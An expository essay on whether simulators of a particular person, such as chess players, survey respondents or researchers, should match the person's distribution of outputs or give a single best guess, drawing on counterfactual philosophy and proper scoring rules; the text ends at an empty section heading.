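# Imitating a person: matching the distribution of plausible outputs or giving a single best guess

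## Two things an imitation of a person could aim at

A simulator of a person is a model that takes in a situation and produces what that person would say or do in it. Most current simulators are language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to continue a passage. Their builders give them a record of the person, such as interviews, survey answers, old messages or published papers. For a simulator of a chess player, the record is a collection of games and the output is a move. People are not fully predictable, even to someone who knows them well, so the builder has to decide what counts as a good output. It could be one of the things the person might have done, chosen with the same probability that the person would have done it, or it could be the one thing the person would most probably have done.

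A researcher facing a new problem could attack it in three ways. She would take approach A, her habit with problems of this sort, with probability 0.58, approach B with probability 0.40, and approach C, the one that works, with probability 0.02. These three numbers are the person's distribution, meaning the probabilities of the different outputs she might produce in one situation. They are specific to her, this problem and this moment, and would be different after she talked with a colleague.

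Suppose a simulator has the exact probabilities of the three approaches. To match her distribution, it picks an approach at random with those probabilities. Each pick is called a draw, and fifty draws give A 29 times, B 20 times and C once, on average. A simulator can instead give its best guess, which is its output when it must name what the person would produce. When there are a few labelled options and only a correct answer earns credit, the best guess is the mode, the single most probable output. Here the mode is A, so the simulator gives A all fifty times. When the guess is a number and the penalty grows with the size of the error, a value in the middle is often a better guess than the mode.

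When the researcher actually chooses, the best guess matches her choice 58 times in 100. A random draw matches it only when both land on the same approach, which has a probability of 0.58² + 0.40² + 0.02², or about 0.50. So a simulator with her exact odds matches her choice less often than one that never outputs B or C. This result depends on the decision to count matches as much as on the simulators, and a scoring rule that grades the stated probabilities would treat the two differently. *Heads or Tails* (2025), a paper on what it takes for a language model to simulate something, considers a simpler case, a fair coin. It counts a model as successful if it answers "Heads" with probability 0.5 and "Tails" with probability 0.5, since those probabilities equal the coin's. A model that always answered "Heads" would call just as many tosses correctly on average, but its probabilities would be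 different from the coin's.

Neither simulator identifies C as the best idea, meaning the most valuable output within the person's range, however improbable. The best-guess simulator never produces C. The distribution-matching simulator produces it occasionally but doesn't mark it as the one that works, since its 0.02 measures how inclined the researcher is to try C, not how likely C is to succeed. A capable researcher should usually be more inclined to try what is more likely to succeed. A presumably became her habit because it had worked before, and most of what she would do one time in fifty is probably a slip or a dead end. C is an exception, so somebody has to test the candidates to find it, and the value of drawing many samples depends on how good that test is.

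An idea can also be rare in a field but fairly natural for one person in it. *MirrorMind* (2025), which describes a system for modelling individual scientists from their papers, cites Barbara McClintock's discovery of "jumping genes", genetic elements that change their position in the genome. Her discovery grew out of decades of her own observations and often went against mainstream views. A good simulator of McClintock might have produced it, while a simulator of the average geneticist of her day would hardly ever have done so. This is a reason to imitate particular people, but it does not help with an idea like C, which is improbable even for the person who could have it.

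### From probabilities to text

A language model builds a reply one token at a time, rather than choosing from a list of options such as A, B and C. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For instance, scores of 3.37, 3.00 and 0 become probabilities of 0.58, 0.40 and 0.02. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

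Choosing each token is a separate step from computing the probabilities, so the same model can serve either target. Choosing at random according to the model's probabilities gives a draw from its distribution. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens those probabilities first, and always taking the most probable token removes chance. Even taking the top token each time does not guarantee the most probable approach, because the researcher could propose A in thousands of wordings. The probability of A is the sum over all of them, while in the single most probable text the researcher may propose a different approach.

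Chess is simpler, since each move comes from a short list. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. The network outputs 4,352 scores, which cover every pair of starting and destination squares, plus promotions. The program removes the illegal moves, applies softmax to the rest and samples a move. When the models play each other, though, Hanna keeps only the five most probable legal moves and lowers the probability of those that the chess engine Stockfish rates as poor. These changes make sense for a base model that learned from players of all strengths, but they also rule out any move ranked sixth or lower, even one the real player might make on rare occasions.

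The probabilities usually come from likelihood training, which fits a model to give high probability to what people actually produced. For each recorded situation, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real output, and training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. With natural logarithms, a model that has the researcher's odds right has a loss of 0.54 when she picks A and 3.9 when she picks C. For this researcher, the average loss is lowest, at about 0.76, when the model's odds equal hers. A model that put all its probability on A would have an infinite loss the first time she picked B. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) says that, with enough representative data and training that runs its course, the model's distribution approaches that of the people who wrote the text.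 That distribution covers many people, so singling out one of them takes further information.

### Who has to choose

Social scientists build simulated survey respondents, often called digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a twin's task as answering new questions as one real individual would. It calls every twin a lossy representation, because no set of inputs fully captures a person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the 2026 revision, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 each person's interview and survey answers and had it choose that person's answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. It chose the person's actual answer 72.8% of the time. Giving everyone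 the sample's most common answer would have scored 59.3%, and random guessing 35%.

That is a best-guess test, and it suits anyone who wants to know what a particular respondent thinks. A pollster wants the spread of answers in a population, and Park and colleagues warn that accuracy about individuals does not guarantee an accurate spread.

Developers of chat assistants need simulated users to train and test their products, and there is a clear case for making these simulators match the whole distribution of user behavior. Real users are sometimes unclear, resist the assistant's suggestions or wander off the task, and Kang and colleagues want a simulator to do the same. Any one of these behaviors may be improbable at a given point in a conversation, so a simulator that always gave the most typical reply could leave them out, and the assistant would never be trained or tested on them.

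The single best guess has long been the standard in chess. *Chessformer* (2026) defines move-matching accuracy as the rate at which a model predicts the move a human played in a real game. Hanna reports a figure of 57.1% for that paper's human-move models. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), which models individual players from small numbers of games, reports both accuracy and perplexity, which falls as the model gives more probability to the move the player made. If a model ranks another move first, its prediction counts as a failure in the accuracy figure whether it gave the real move a probability of 0.40 or 0.02, but its perplexity is better at 0.40.

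Imitations of researchers are newer, and their purposes differ. *DeepConnect* (2026) describes a tool for people looking for collaborators in other disciplines. It simulates a candidate from the abstracts of their papers, so that the user can rehearse questions before making contact. Such a user needs the likely answer. The tool also instructs the model to base its output only on the publication record, which is a sound guard against invention and would normally exclude anything like C. *MirrorMind* is more ambitious and draws on a scientist's background to propose new research directions, a purpose for which the most typical proposal may be the least interesting.

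The largest hopes come from people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. *Project MIRI as a Service*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes fine-tuning a language model on the writings of alignment researchers as a rough substitute for uploading their minds. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of the field.) *Preparing for AI assisted alignment research we need data*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that models that imitate humans will level off at or below human performance, but that they will still speed up research greatly because people can run any number of copies at high speed.

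The size of the gain depends on the target. A thousand copies of the best-guess simulator all propose A, while a thousand draws from the researcher's distribution include about twenty proposals of C. Alignment research can also be automated without imitating anyone. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, study automated researchers that propose training methods and data. They judge these automated researchers by whether the resulting models do better on safety benchmarks, regardless of what a particular expert would have tried.

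### One observation per situation

None of these builders can tell from the record how likely the researcher was to pick A. She meets her problem once and picks A, so the record would be the same whether her probability of picking A was 0.58 or 1. The same problem affects the test that *Project MIRI as a Service* suggests, comparing the model's answers with the researcher's own. If the model answers B when she answers A, the difference could be an error or just her ordinary variation.

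Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* that the same person in the same context could say many different things, yet earlier training methods score a model against the one recorded reply. They propose rewarding replies that a judge cannot tell from the real user's. The model then no longer has to copy the recorded reply, but the reward does not teach it how often the person would give each possible reply. A judge who sees one reply at a time has little chance of telling a simulator that always proposes A from one that proposes A 58% of the time, because A is a believable proposal for this researcher.

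Likelihood training gets round this difficulty by pooling similar situations. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, describe it as distribution matching, although their data contain only one real next turn for each point in a conversation. The model can still learn odds because many situations resemble each other. If the researcher has faced a hundred comparable problems and taken A on 58 of them, a model that treats the hundred as alike will give A a probability of 0.58. This assumes that the problems really are alike, which is less safe to assume for a new research problem than for a survey question. Rare outputs are the hardest to learn this way. Even if the hundred problems are perfectly comparable, there is a 13% chance that the record contains no C.

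In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) object that move accuracy penalises natural human variance. For 16 past champions, they compared the overall pattern of a model's moves with the champion's, using a distance from 0 (identical) to 1. Models tuned to each champion matched the champion's actual move 45.5% of the time. Adding a search through possible continuations lowered this to 26.3% but brought the overall patterns closer, reducing the distance from 0.141 to 0.101.

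The two targets seem to differ in practice here, though the evidence is weak. Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from smoothing in the search and in the measurement. Each model also supplied only its top move in each position, so the result concerns a champion's habits across many positions and cannot show how his choices would vary in any one of them. Hanna's comparison is similarly limited. It compares the openings and results of simulated games with those of 1,609 real games between the eight players, which is enough to expose wrong habits but too coarse to check the probability of a single move.

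The direct remedy is to ask the same person again. Park and colleagues did so after two weeks, and their participants repeated their own earlier answers to the General Social Survey questions 79.5% of the time. Such repeat data is rare, and it shows that a single recorded answer is an unstable target. Two answers are still too few to show a distribution, and some of the disagreement will reflect opinions that changed in the meantime. Repeating the question is harder still for a research problem. A researcher who has spent two weeks on approach A knows things about the problem that she did not know when she chose it, so asking her to choose again does not repeat the original question.

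## What the person would have said and what they might have said

If the researcher never faces a problem, she gives no answer to compare with a simulator's. A builder can still ask what she would have proposed, and a best guess looks like an answer to that question. A claim about what she would have proposed is a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen, or would have happened, in a situation that need not be real. Philosophers disagree over whether a counterfactual can be true when things could have gone more than one way. If it cannot, and she could have proposed more than one thing, then there is no fact about what she would have proposed that could make the simulator that outputs A right.

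### One closest world or several

Robert Stalnaker's 1968 account uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. On this account, she would have proposed A if she proposes A in the world most like ours in which she faces the problem. Stalnaker assumed that there is always exactly one most similar world. She either proposes A in that world or does not, so either she would have proposed A or she would not have. This principle is called conditional excluded middle. It says that (P > Q) or (P > not-Q) holds for every P and Q, where P > Q means "if P were the case, Q would be the case". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives an equivalent version for lists. If she would have proposed A, B or C, then one of the three is the approach she would have proposed, which gives the single output that a best guess seems to need.

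David Lewis rejected the principle in 1973 because he thought that two possible worlds could be equally close to the actual one. He borrowed an example from Quine in which the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi are compatriots. Neither "Bizet would have been Italian" nor "Verdi would have been French" seems true. Lewis also defined "might" in terms of "would", so that "she might have proposed B" means "it is false that she would not have proposed B". Our researcher might have proposed A and might have proposed something else, so for Lewis it is false that she would have proposed A and false that she would not have.

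Stalnaker's principle and Lewis's link between "would" and "might" are hard to accept together, because they jointly imply that if she might have proposed C, which has a probability of 0.02, then she would have proposed it.

Ordinary judgments about probability favour Stalnaker. Most people think a fair coin that was never tossed is 50% likely to Stalnaker-style have landed heads if it had been tossed, and 50% likely to have landed tails. The two claims exclude each other, so it is 100% likely that one of them is true, which is hard to explain if both are false. Mandelkern (2018), in *Talking about Worlds*, argues that judgments about how confident to be support Stalnaker's principle and count against Lewis's link. By the same reasoning, it is 58% likely that the researcher would have proposed A.

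However, Stalnaker's principle gives less support to the best guess than it appears to. Stalnaker replied to the Bizet example that "closest" is vague. Each way of making it precise makes one of the two claims true, but nothing settles which way is correct. Likewise, there is some approach the researcher would have proposed, but no fact about which one. If a simulator outputs A, there is then no fact about whether it is right.

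### Why a high probability is not enough

Stalnaker later told two stories about a fair coin. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss the coin, and someone runs off with it before they see how it landed. Tweedledee is certain it landed heads and Tweedledum is certain it landed tails. Neither has any reason for his belief, but one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker held that neither is right in this case unless some further fact determines how it would have landed.

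Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, goes further and says both are wrong about the toss that never happened. His slogan is "chanciness undermines wouldiness", meaning that if the toss is a matter of chance, the set-up fixes the probability of heads but nothing fixes the result.

He applies this even to a coin that lands heads with probability 0.999999. If such a high probability made it true that the coin would land heads, the same would hold for each of 100 million tosses, so all of them would land heads. But such a run has 100 tails on average, and the probability of getting none is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The rule that very probable things would happen therefore also implies that the run would not be all heads, which is a contradiction. Raising the threshold for "very probable" does not help, because a longer run produces the same contradiction.

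A milder version of this problem affects simulators. Suppose that a person answers 500 routine questions and gives her usual answer to each with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The best guess for each question is her usual answer, and each guess is 99% likely to be right. But together the guesses describe someone who gives her usual answer all 500 times. The chance of that is only about 0.7%, and on average she gives a different answer five times.

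Hájek does not conclude that people should stop making "would" claims. He thinks that most of them are false but still reasonable to assert.

### What free people would do

Theologians had a version of this dispute about people rather than coins. In the 1580s the Jesuits and the Dominicans argued about how God could control history if human actions are free, in the sense that neither logic nor prior causes determine them. The Jesuit Luis de Molina answered that God knows with certainty what every possible free creature would do in every possible situation, and arranges the situations accordingly. The Jesuits called this middle knowledge. One of their favourite texts was a story in First Samuel. David, in the city of Keilah, asks God whether King Saul will come for him and whether the men of the city will then hand him over. God says yes to both, so David leaves, and neither happens.

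Adams (1977), in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, asks what could have made it true that Saul would have besieged Keilah if David had stayed. No siege took place, so the claim cannot be true by matching a real event. If the siege followed necessarily from David's staying, Saul would not have been free. Saul intended to attack, but a free person can change his mind or act out of character. His intentions and character therefore support only the weaker claim that he would probably have besieged the city.

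The builder of a simulator has evidence of the same sort. Interviews and papers show a person's character, intentions and habits. If Adams is right, even a complete record of these could establish only what she would probably have said, however capable the model. Molina said that God's perfect intellect could know with certainty what is in itself uncertain. His fellow Jesuit Francisco Suárez objected that nobody, not even God, can understand more about a thing than there is to understand.

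Suárez thought instead that each possible person has the property of being someone who would do a certain thing in a certain situation, and that nothing else explains why. Adams replies that he has no idea what such a property would be, though he admits that this reply is hard to use against someone who claims to understand it. Otte (1987), in *A defense of middle knowledge*, argues that Adams has not shown claims about what a person would do to be necessarily false. Craig (1992), in *Hasker on Divine Knowledge*, holds that these claims are true or false because of how the actual world is. Even if Otte and Craig are right, someone building an imitation of a person would have to find out which of these claims are true, and the evidence would still be the person's record.

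### An argument for the distribution

These disputes suggest an argument for aiming at the person's distribution:

1. In the situation as described, the person has a real chance of producing more than one output.
2. If so, no single output is the one the person would have produced.
3. A simulator can be right only where there is a fact to be right about, and the only facts left are the probabilities of the outputs.

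It follows that, for a situation the person never faced, only the simulator's probabilities can be right or wrong.

One can resist the first premise by saying that behavior looks chancy only because the description leaves so much out. *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals* (Leitgeb, 2009) allows that exceptions to a "would" claim may arise either because the world is chancy or because the if-clause is imprecise. Adding detail to the if-clause can change the outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), a match would have lit if someone had struck it, but not if they had struck it in a room without oxygen. "If she had faced the problem" leaves out what the researcher had read that week and whom she had just talked to. Perhaps such details would fix her choice completely, and 0.58 is just the combined probability of the details that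 lead to A.

In *Heads or Tails*, a coin is in either a heads-causing or a tails-causing state before the toss, and the laws of physics then determine how it lands. An observer who cannot tell these states apart gives each a probability of 0.5, and the language model's outputs have to match these probabilities. The paper tests a model that gives "Heads" 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. If the program always takes the more probable word, the distance from the observer's probabilities is 0.500, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it samples between the two words, the distance falls to about 0.011. So a distribution can be the right target even for a deterministic system, when the details that determine the outcome are unavailable.

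This standard is harder to apply to a person than to a fair coin, because nobody knows the odds of each thing the researcher might say. An observer with a mistaken idea of her would count a simulator that shares the mistake as a success. The paper also sets aside interventions, such as someone deliberately placing the coin heads up. Users of a simulated researcher will often want to intervene, for example by giving her a hint to see how she responds. A simulator could have the right odds without the hint and still get her response to it wrong.

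So the conclusion would mostly hold even if the first premise were false. Even if a full description would settle her choice, we would still need to know which details would have been in place had she faced the problem, and that question has no clear answer either. But extra detail does bring the two targets closer together. If it raises the probability of A to 0.98, with the rest on B, the best guess matches her choice 98 times in 100 and a random draw about 96 times. For settled opinions, the choice of target therefore makes little difference to accuracy on a single question. It matters more for a new research problem, where her odds are closer to even.

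Stalnaker and Hájek disagree about the second premise, and several philosophers have looked for ways to reject it. Leitgeb (2012) counts a "would" claim as true or approximately true when the conditional chance is very high. The best guess would then count as true or approximately true for firm habits, but not for A, which has a chance of only 0.58. Stefánsson (2017) proposes that basic facts about what would have happened make such claims true, even when the outcome is a matter of chance. He accepts that these facts are unobservable, so a builder could neither train a simulator on them nor check its outputs against them. Wolfgang Schwarz, replying to Hájek, says that "she could have proposed C" and "she would not have proposed C" can both be true, although they cannot both have a chance of 1.

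None of this changes the probabilities a simulator needs. Hájek (2014) distinguishes the probability of a counterfactual from the probability of its second half given its first. A follower of Stalnaker can say that "she would have proposed A" is 58% likely to be true, while Hájek can say that the sentence is false but that the chance of her proposing A, given that she faces the problem, is 58%.

The third premise does not favor a single random draw over the best guess. If no single output is the one she would have given, a draw of B is no more correct than a best guess of A. Only the stated probabilities, or a set of draws large enough to reveal them, can match the facts. But it is still true that she would probably have proposed A, and Adams says that claims of this kind were enough for David to act on, if he was prudent. People who need one answer can use the best guess in the same way,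 as a summary of the distribution.

A single best guess can be a poor summary of what a person might have said. If she might have proposed any of three approaches, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the best guess would be the first, but she would probably have proposed one of the other two.

### Variability and ignorance

The two stories about the stolen coin also separate two reasons for uncertainty. After the unseen toss, there is a result that Tweedledee doesn't know but the thief could tell him, whereas if nobody tosses the coin, there is no result to know. Simulating a person usually involves both kinds of uncertainty. The person's own variability would remain even if the builder knew her distribution exactly. A better record can reduce the uncertainty about what that distribution is.

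The simulator's predictive distribution, meaning its own probabilities for her output, combines the two. It is the average of the distributions she might have, each weighted by its probability given the record. Suppose the record leaves two possibilities, each with probability 0.5. She may pick A, B and C with probabilities 0.58, 0.40 and 0.02, like the researcher described earlier, or with probabilities 0.02, 0.40 and 0.58. The predictive distribution is then 0.30 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.30 for C.

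B is therefore the mode of the predictive distribution, even though it is not her most likely choice under either possibility. It is still the best single guess on this evidence, since it matches her choice 40% of the time, while A or C would match it only 30% of the time. But B comes out ahead only because the distribution averages two possibilities, one of which is false, so it is a mistake to read B as her most typical approach.

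The draws are misleading too. Fifty of them would include C about 15 times, but if she is the researcher who favours A, she would pick C only about once in fifty. Someone looking at the draws would think her far more changeable than she is, and might credit her with an idea that appeared mostly because the simulator was uncertain who she was. That matters to anyone who wants to know what *she* could have come up with, though it does not make C a worse idea.

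A single observation can change the simulator's prediction a lot. If she picks A on one comparable problem, the probability that she is the researcher who favours A rises from 0.5 to about 0.97. The prediction for the next such problem is then about 0.56 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.04 for C, which is close to her own distribution. If the simulator had started with her distribution, seeing her pick A would not have changed its prediction for the next problem.

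Whether something counts as variability or ignorance depends on what the situation includes. The researcher's reading that week is a source of variability when the question is how she handles problems of this sort, but a source of ignorance when the question is about one particular Tuesday. A builder therefore has to describe the situation before asking whether the simulator's outputs have the right spread.

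### The test with Daniel Dennett

In a well-known experiment, described in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Readers then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

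The 25 experts on Dennett's work identified his own answer 51% of the time, well above chance but below the 80% the researchers had expected. On two of the ten questions, they chose at least one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. The 98 ordinary research participants were near chance at telling the model's answers from those of a human philosopher.

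GPT-3 is many generations old, so these figures don't show what current models can do. *From Text to Discovery*, a 2026 review of language models in research, still cites the experiment as evidence of how well such models can imitate philosophers. The design is still useful for seeing what a test of this kind can measure.

If the model had matched Dennett's distribution exactly, his answer and the model's four would have been five draws from the same distribution. Readers could then have picked his answer no more than 20% of the time on average, unless they already knew what he had said. The experts picked it 51% of the time, so the model's distribution differed from his in ways that readers could notice. A score of 20% would not have shown that the distributions matched, because readers could have missed that the model gave some answers too often or too rarely, as long as each one sounded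 like him.

The test also measures best guesses poorly. A simulator that gave its best guess four times would produce four nearly identical answers. If Dennett had said something else, readers could easily pick out his answer as the odd one, however good the guess was. A fair test of the best guess would measure whether the model's answer took the same position as Dennett's, but these readers judged only which answer was his.

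The two questions on which a model's answer beat Dennett's are harder to interpret. The experts may have chosen the answer that seemed most typical of Dennett, when his actual answer that day was untypical. In that case, the model's answer could have been closer than his own to what he would usually have said. The experts may also have been wrong about him. To decide between these explanations, someone would have had to ask Dennett the same questions several times, which is no longer possible because he died in 2024.

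## How to score a prediction of what a person will say

With a suitable scoring rule, builders can reward a simulator for having the right probabilities even if they have only one recorded answer per question. A scoring rule is a formula that computes a number from the stated probabilities and the actual outcome. When the number is a loss, lower is better.

### Rewarding the right probabilities

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected loss by stating the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper if stating any other probabilities gives a higher expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Two of their examples, the Brier score and the log score, suit a choice between options such as A, B and C.

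The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems could lead forecasters to predict something other than what they expected. He proposed a score that would give them no reason to. For a simulator that gives each option i a probability q(i), the two losses are:

- Brier loss = Σ (q(i) − o(i))², where the sum runs over all the options and o(i) is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others
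- Log loss = −ln q(c), where c is the option the person chose

The Brier loss runs from 0 to 2. The log loss has no upper limit and is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms. Likelihood training lowers this loss. Gneiting and Raftery trace it back at least to the statistician I. J. Good's 1952 *Rational Decisions* (reprinted in 1992), which suggests a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates.

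Suppose that the person's real probability for option i is p(i). The average loss over everything she might choose then splits into two parts:

- Expected Brier loss = (1 − Σ p(i)²) + Σ (q(i) − p(i))²
- Expected log loss = −Σ p(i) ln p(i) + Σ p(i) ln (p(i)/q(i))

In both formulas, the first part depends only on how variable the person is. The second part depends on the simulator's errors, and is never negative and zero only when the simulator's probabilities equal the person's. For the log loss, the second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the researcher with odds of 0.58, 0.40 and 0.02, the first parts are 0.50 and 0.76 nats, and no simulator can have a lower expected loss.

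One choice per problem is enough to score a simulator because expected losses add up. Suppose a person chooses once on each of 200 problems, with different odds on each. The expected loss on each problem is lowest when the simulator's odds match the person's, so a simulator with the right odds on all 200 has the lowest expected total. A worse simulator can get lucky on one problem, but luck matters less as the number of problems grows.

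Average loss can rank simulators, but it doesn't show how closely the best one matches the person. A log loss of 0.80 could come from a nearly perfect model of a changeable person or a poor model of a predictable one, because nobody knows how much of the loss is due to the person's own unpredictability. For the same reason, Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations. If a simulator has a lower loss on survey questions than on research problems, the survey questions may just be easier to predict.

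All strictly proper rules have the same ideal forecast, but they penalise errors differently. The log loss depends only on the probability the simulator gave to the option the person chose, while the Brier loss also depends on how it spread the rest of its probability. These differences can affect training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to forecast real-world events with five proper rules. The model trained on the Brier score had the lowest Brier loss, while the one trained on the log score had the best log score and the smallest mismatch between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The models differed less in overall accuracy.

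### Why accuracy punishes a perfect imitation

Counting matches gives a different ranking. The table shows long-run averages for three simulators of the researcher. One uses her exact probabilities, one always outputs A, and one gives C a probability of only 0.002 and raises the probabilities of A and B in proportion.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Brier loss | Log loss (nats) | Top choice matches hers | Random draw matches hers |
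|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58, 0.40, 0.02 (her own) | 0.503 | 0.761 | 58% | 49.7% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.840 | infinite | 58% | 58% |
| 0.591, 0.407, 0.002 | 0.504 | 0.789 | 58% | 50.6% |

Both proper losses rank the simulator that uses her own odds first. If the test compares only each simulator's top choice with hers, all three tie. A simulator with odds of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 would tie with them too, since A would still be its top choice. Gneiting and Raftery classify this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper, because the right probabilities get the best expected score but so do many wrong ones.

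If the test takes one random draw from each simulator, the perfect imitation comes last. The chance of a match is Σ p(i)q(i), so a simulator's score rises as it moves probability from B to A and is highest when all of it is on A. This amounts to what Gneiting and Raftery call the linear score, where the reward is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. They show that it is not proper, despite its intuitive appeal, because it rewards forecasters for exaggerating the most likely outcomes.

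Brier made a similar point with an example in which it rained on three of ten occasions. Forecasting a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. Forecasting "no rain" with certainty every time would have been right on seven occasions but scored worse, at 0.60.

Many simulators produce text without giving probabilities for the possible replies. A builder can still score them properly by sampling several replies to each question. Gneiting and Raftery describe a family of scores that need only a measure of distance between replies. The loss is the average distance between the sampled replies and the person's actual reply, minus half the average distance between pairs of sampled replies. The first term alone would reward a simulator for always giving the same safe reply, so the second gives credit for variety.

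In the researcher's case, the distance can be 0 for the same approach and 1 for different ones. Draws from her exact odds differ from her choice 50.3% of the time and from each other equally often, so the loss is 0.503 − 0.503/2, or about 0.25. Always saying A gives a loss of 0.42 − 0 = 0.42. These are half the Brier losses in the table, so the score is strictly proper here. With finer distances, the method also works for numbers, or for texts that a program has turned into points in space, if the distance meets a mathematical condition. Ordinary straight-line distance meets it. But the score is only as good as the distance. If the distance treats two opposed proposals as close because their wording is similar, confusing them adds little to a simulator's loss.

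### Which single answer each loss rewards

When a simulator has to give one answer, the best answer depends on the loss function. Suppose someone asks the researcher how many weeks a project will take. She would say 4 with probability 0.40, 6 with probability 0.35 and 20 with probability 0.25.

- Zero-one loss, which is 0 for an exact match and 1 otherwise, is lowest on average for the mode, 4 weeks.
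- Absolute error, the size of the difference, is lowest on average for the median, 6 weeks.
- Squared error is lowest on average for the mean, 8.7 weeks.

She would never say 8.7 weeks, but under squared error it is the best prediction of what she will say.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the wrong loss can rank a forecaster who always gives the same number above one who knows the process being forecast. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters over 100,000 days. The statistician knew the process that generated the prices and forecast its true mean each day. The optimist always forecast 5, and the pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist did better than her on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist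 did better on error relative to the forecast, 0.87 to 0.97. She did worse on these measures because she forecast the mean whichever loss was used. A fourth forecaster, who knew the same process but chose the best forecast for each loss, had an absolute error of 0.86.

Gneiting recommends that anyone requesting a forecast either announce the loss in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean. Most requests for a "best guess" do neither, and people interpret them differently. In *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019), Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt studied nearly 4,000 answers to a survey question about respondents' future earnings. The answers were consistent with people giving their single most likely income, but not with the mean or median. Federal Reserve staff forecasts of American economic growth were consistent with the mean instead.

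A builder might grade a simulator's free-text reply by its similarity to the recorded one. The best guess is then the reply with the highest average similarity to everything the person might say, which can be something she would never say. Suppose she might propose any of three unrelated approaches, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the similarity between any two of them is 0. Naming the most likely approach scores 0.40 on average. A vague reply that touches on all three, with a similarity of 0.5 to each, scores 0.50. A builder who trains or selects simulators with such a score should therefore expect vague replies, even if the person is always specific.

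### The mode of a continuous quantity

Zero-one loss works for the mode when the options form a list. If the output can be any number on a continuous scale, an exact match has probability zero, so every forecast gets the same expected loss. The mode is then the point of highest probability density, and identifying it would require a different loss. Statisticians say that a loss elicits a feature of a distribution if stating that feature always gives the lowest expected loss. For example, absolute error elicits the median.

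*The mode functional is not elicitable* (Heinrich, 2014) proves that no loss elicits the mode for continuous distributions in general. The proof relies on distributions with a very tall, narrow peak that contains almost none of the probability. The mode is at this peak, but any number of observations could miss it.

*Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) proves that no loss elicits the mode, even for continuous densities with only one peak. The proof uses distributions that are almost flat over some interval, with a slight peak at one of two points. A loss that elicits the mode must give a lower expected loss to whichever point has the peak. As the peak shrinks, both distributions approach the same flat one, so the two forecasts must have the same expected loss on it. This must hold for every interval and every pair of points within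 it, so the loss can hardly depend on the forecast.

Some features that no loss elicits directly can be computed from features that losses do elicit. The variance, for example, can be computed from the mean and the mean of the squares. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) showed that the mode cannot be computed this way from any finite number of quantities, provided those quantities meet a fairly weak condition.

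A practical alternative is to accept near misses. If any forecast within one week of the person's answer counts as correct, the best forecast is the middle of the two-week interval most likely to contain the answer. As the tolerance shrinks, this midpoint approaches the mode. Gneiting cites a proposal from survival analysis to count a predicted lifetime of two months as reasonably accurate if the patient dies after one to four months. The tolerance specifies how precise an answer the user needs, which is often more useful to know than the exact mode.

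Even so, the midpoint can be hard to estimate. Dearborn and Frongillo took 10,000 samples from a distribution with two peaks and repeated this 1,000 times for each of six tolerances. With the best tolerance, the estimate was closer to the true mode than to the other peak in only 447 of the 1,000 trials. They had chosen a hard case, in which the peaks were almost equally high and the higher one was much narrower. But a person who wavers between a precise habitual answer and a looser range of alternatives could produce a distribution like this.

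This matters for quantities such as time estimates, and for attempts to find the "most typical" reply among texts that a program has turned into points in space. A builder can still find the most likely chess move or survey answer.

### What average scores miss about rare outputs

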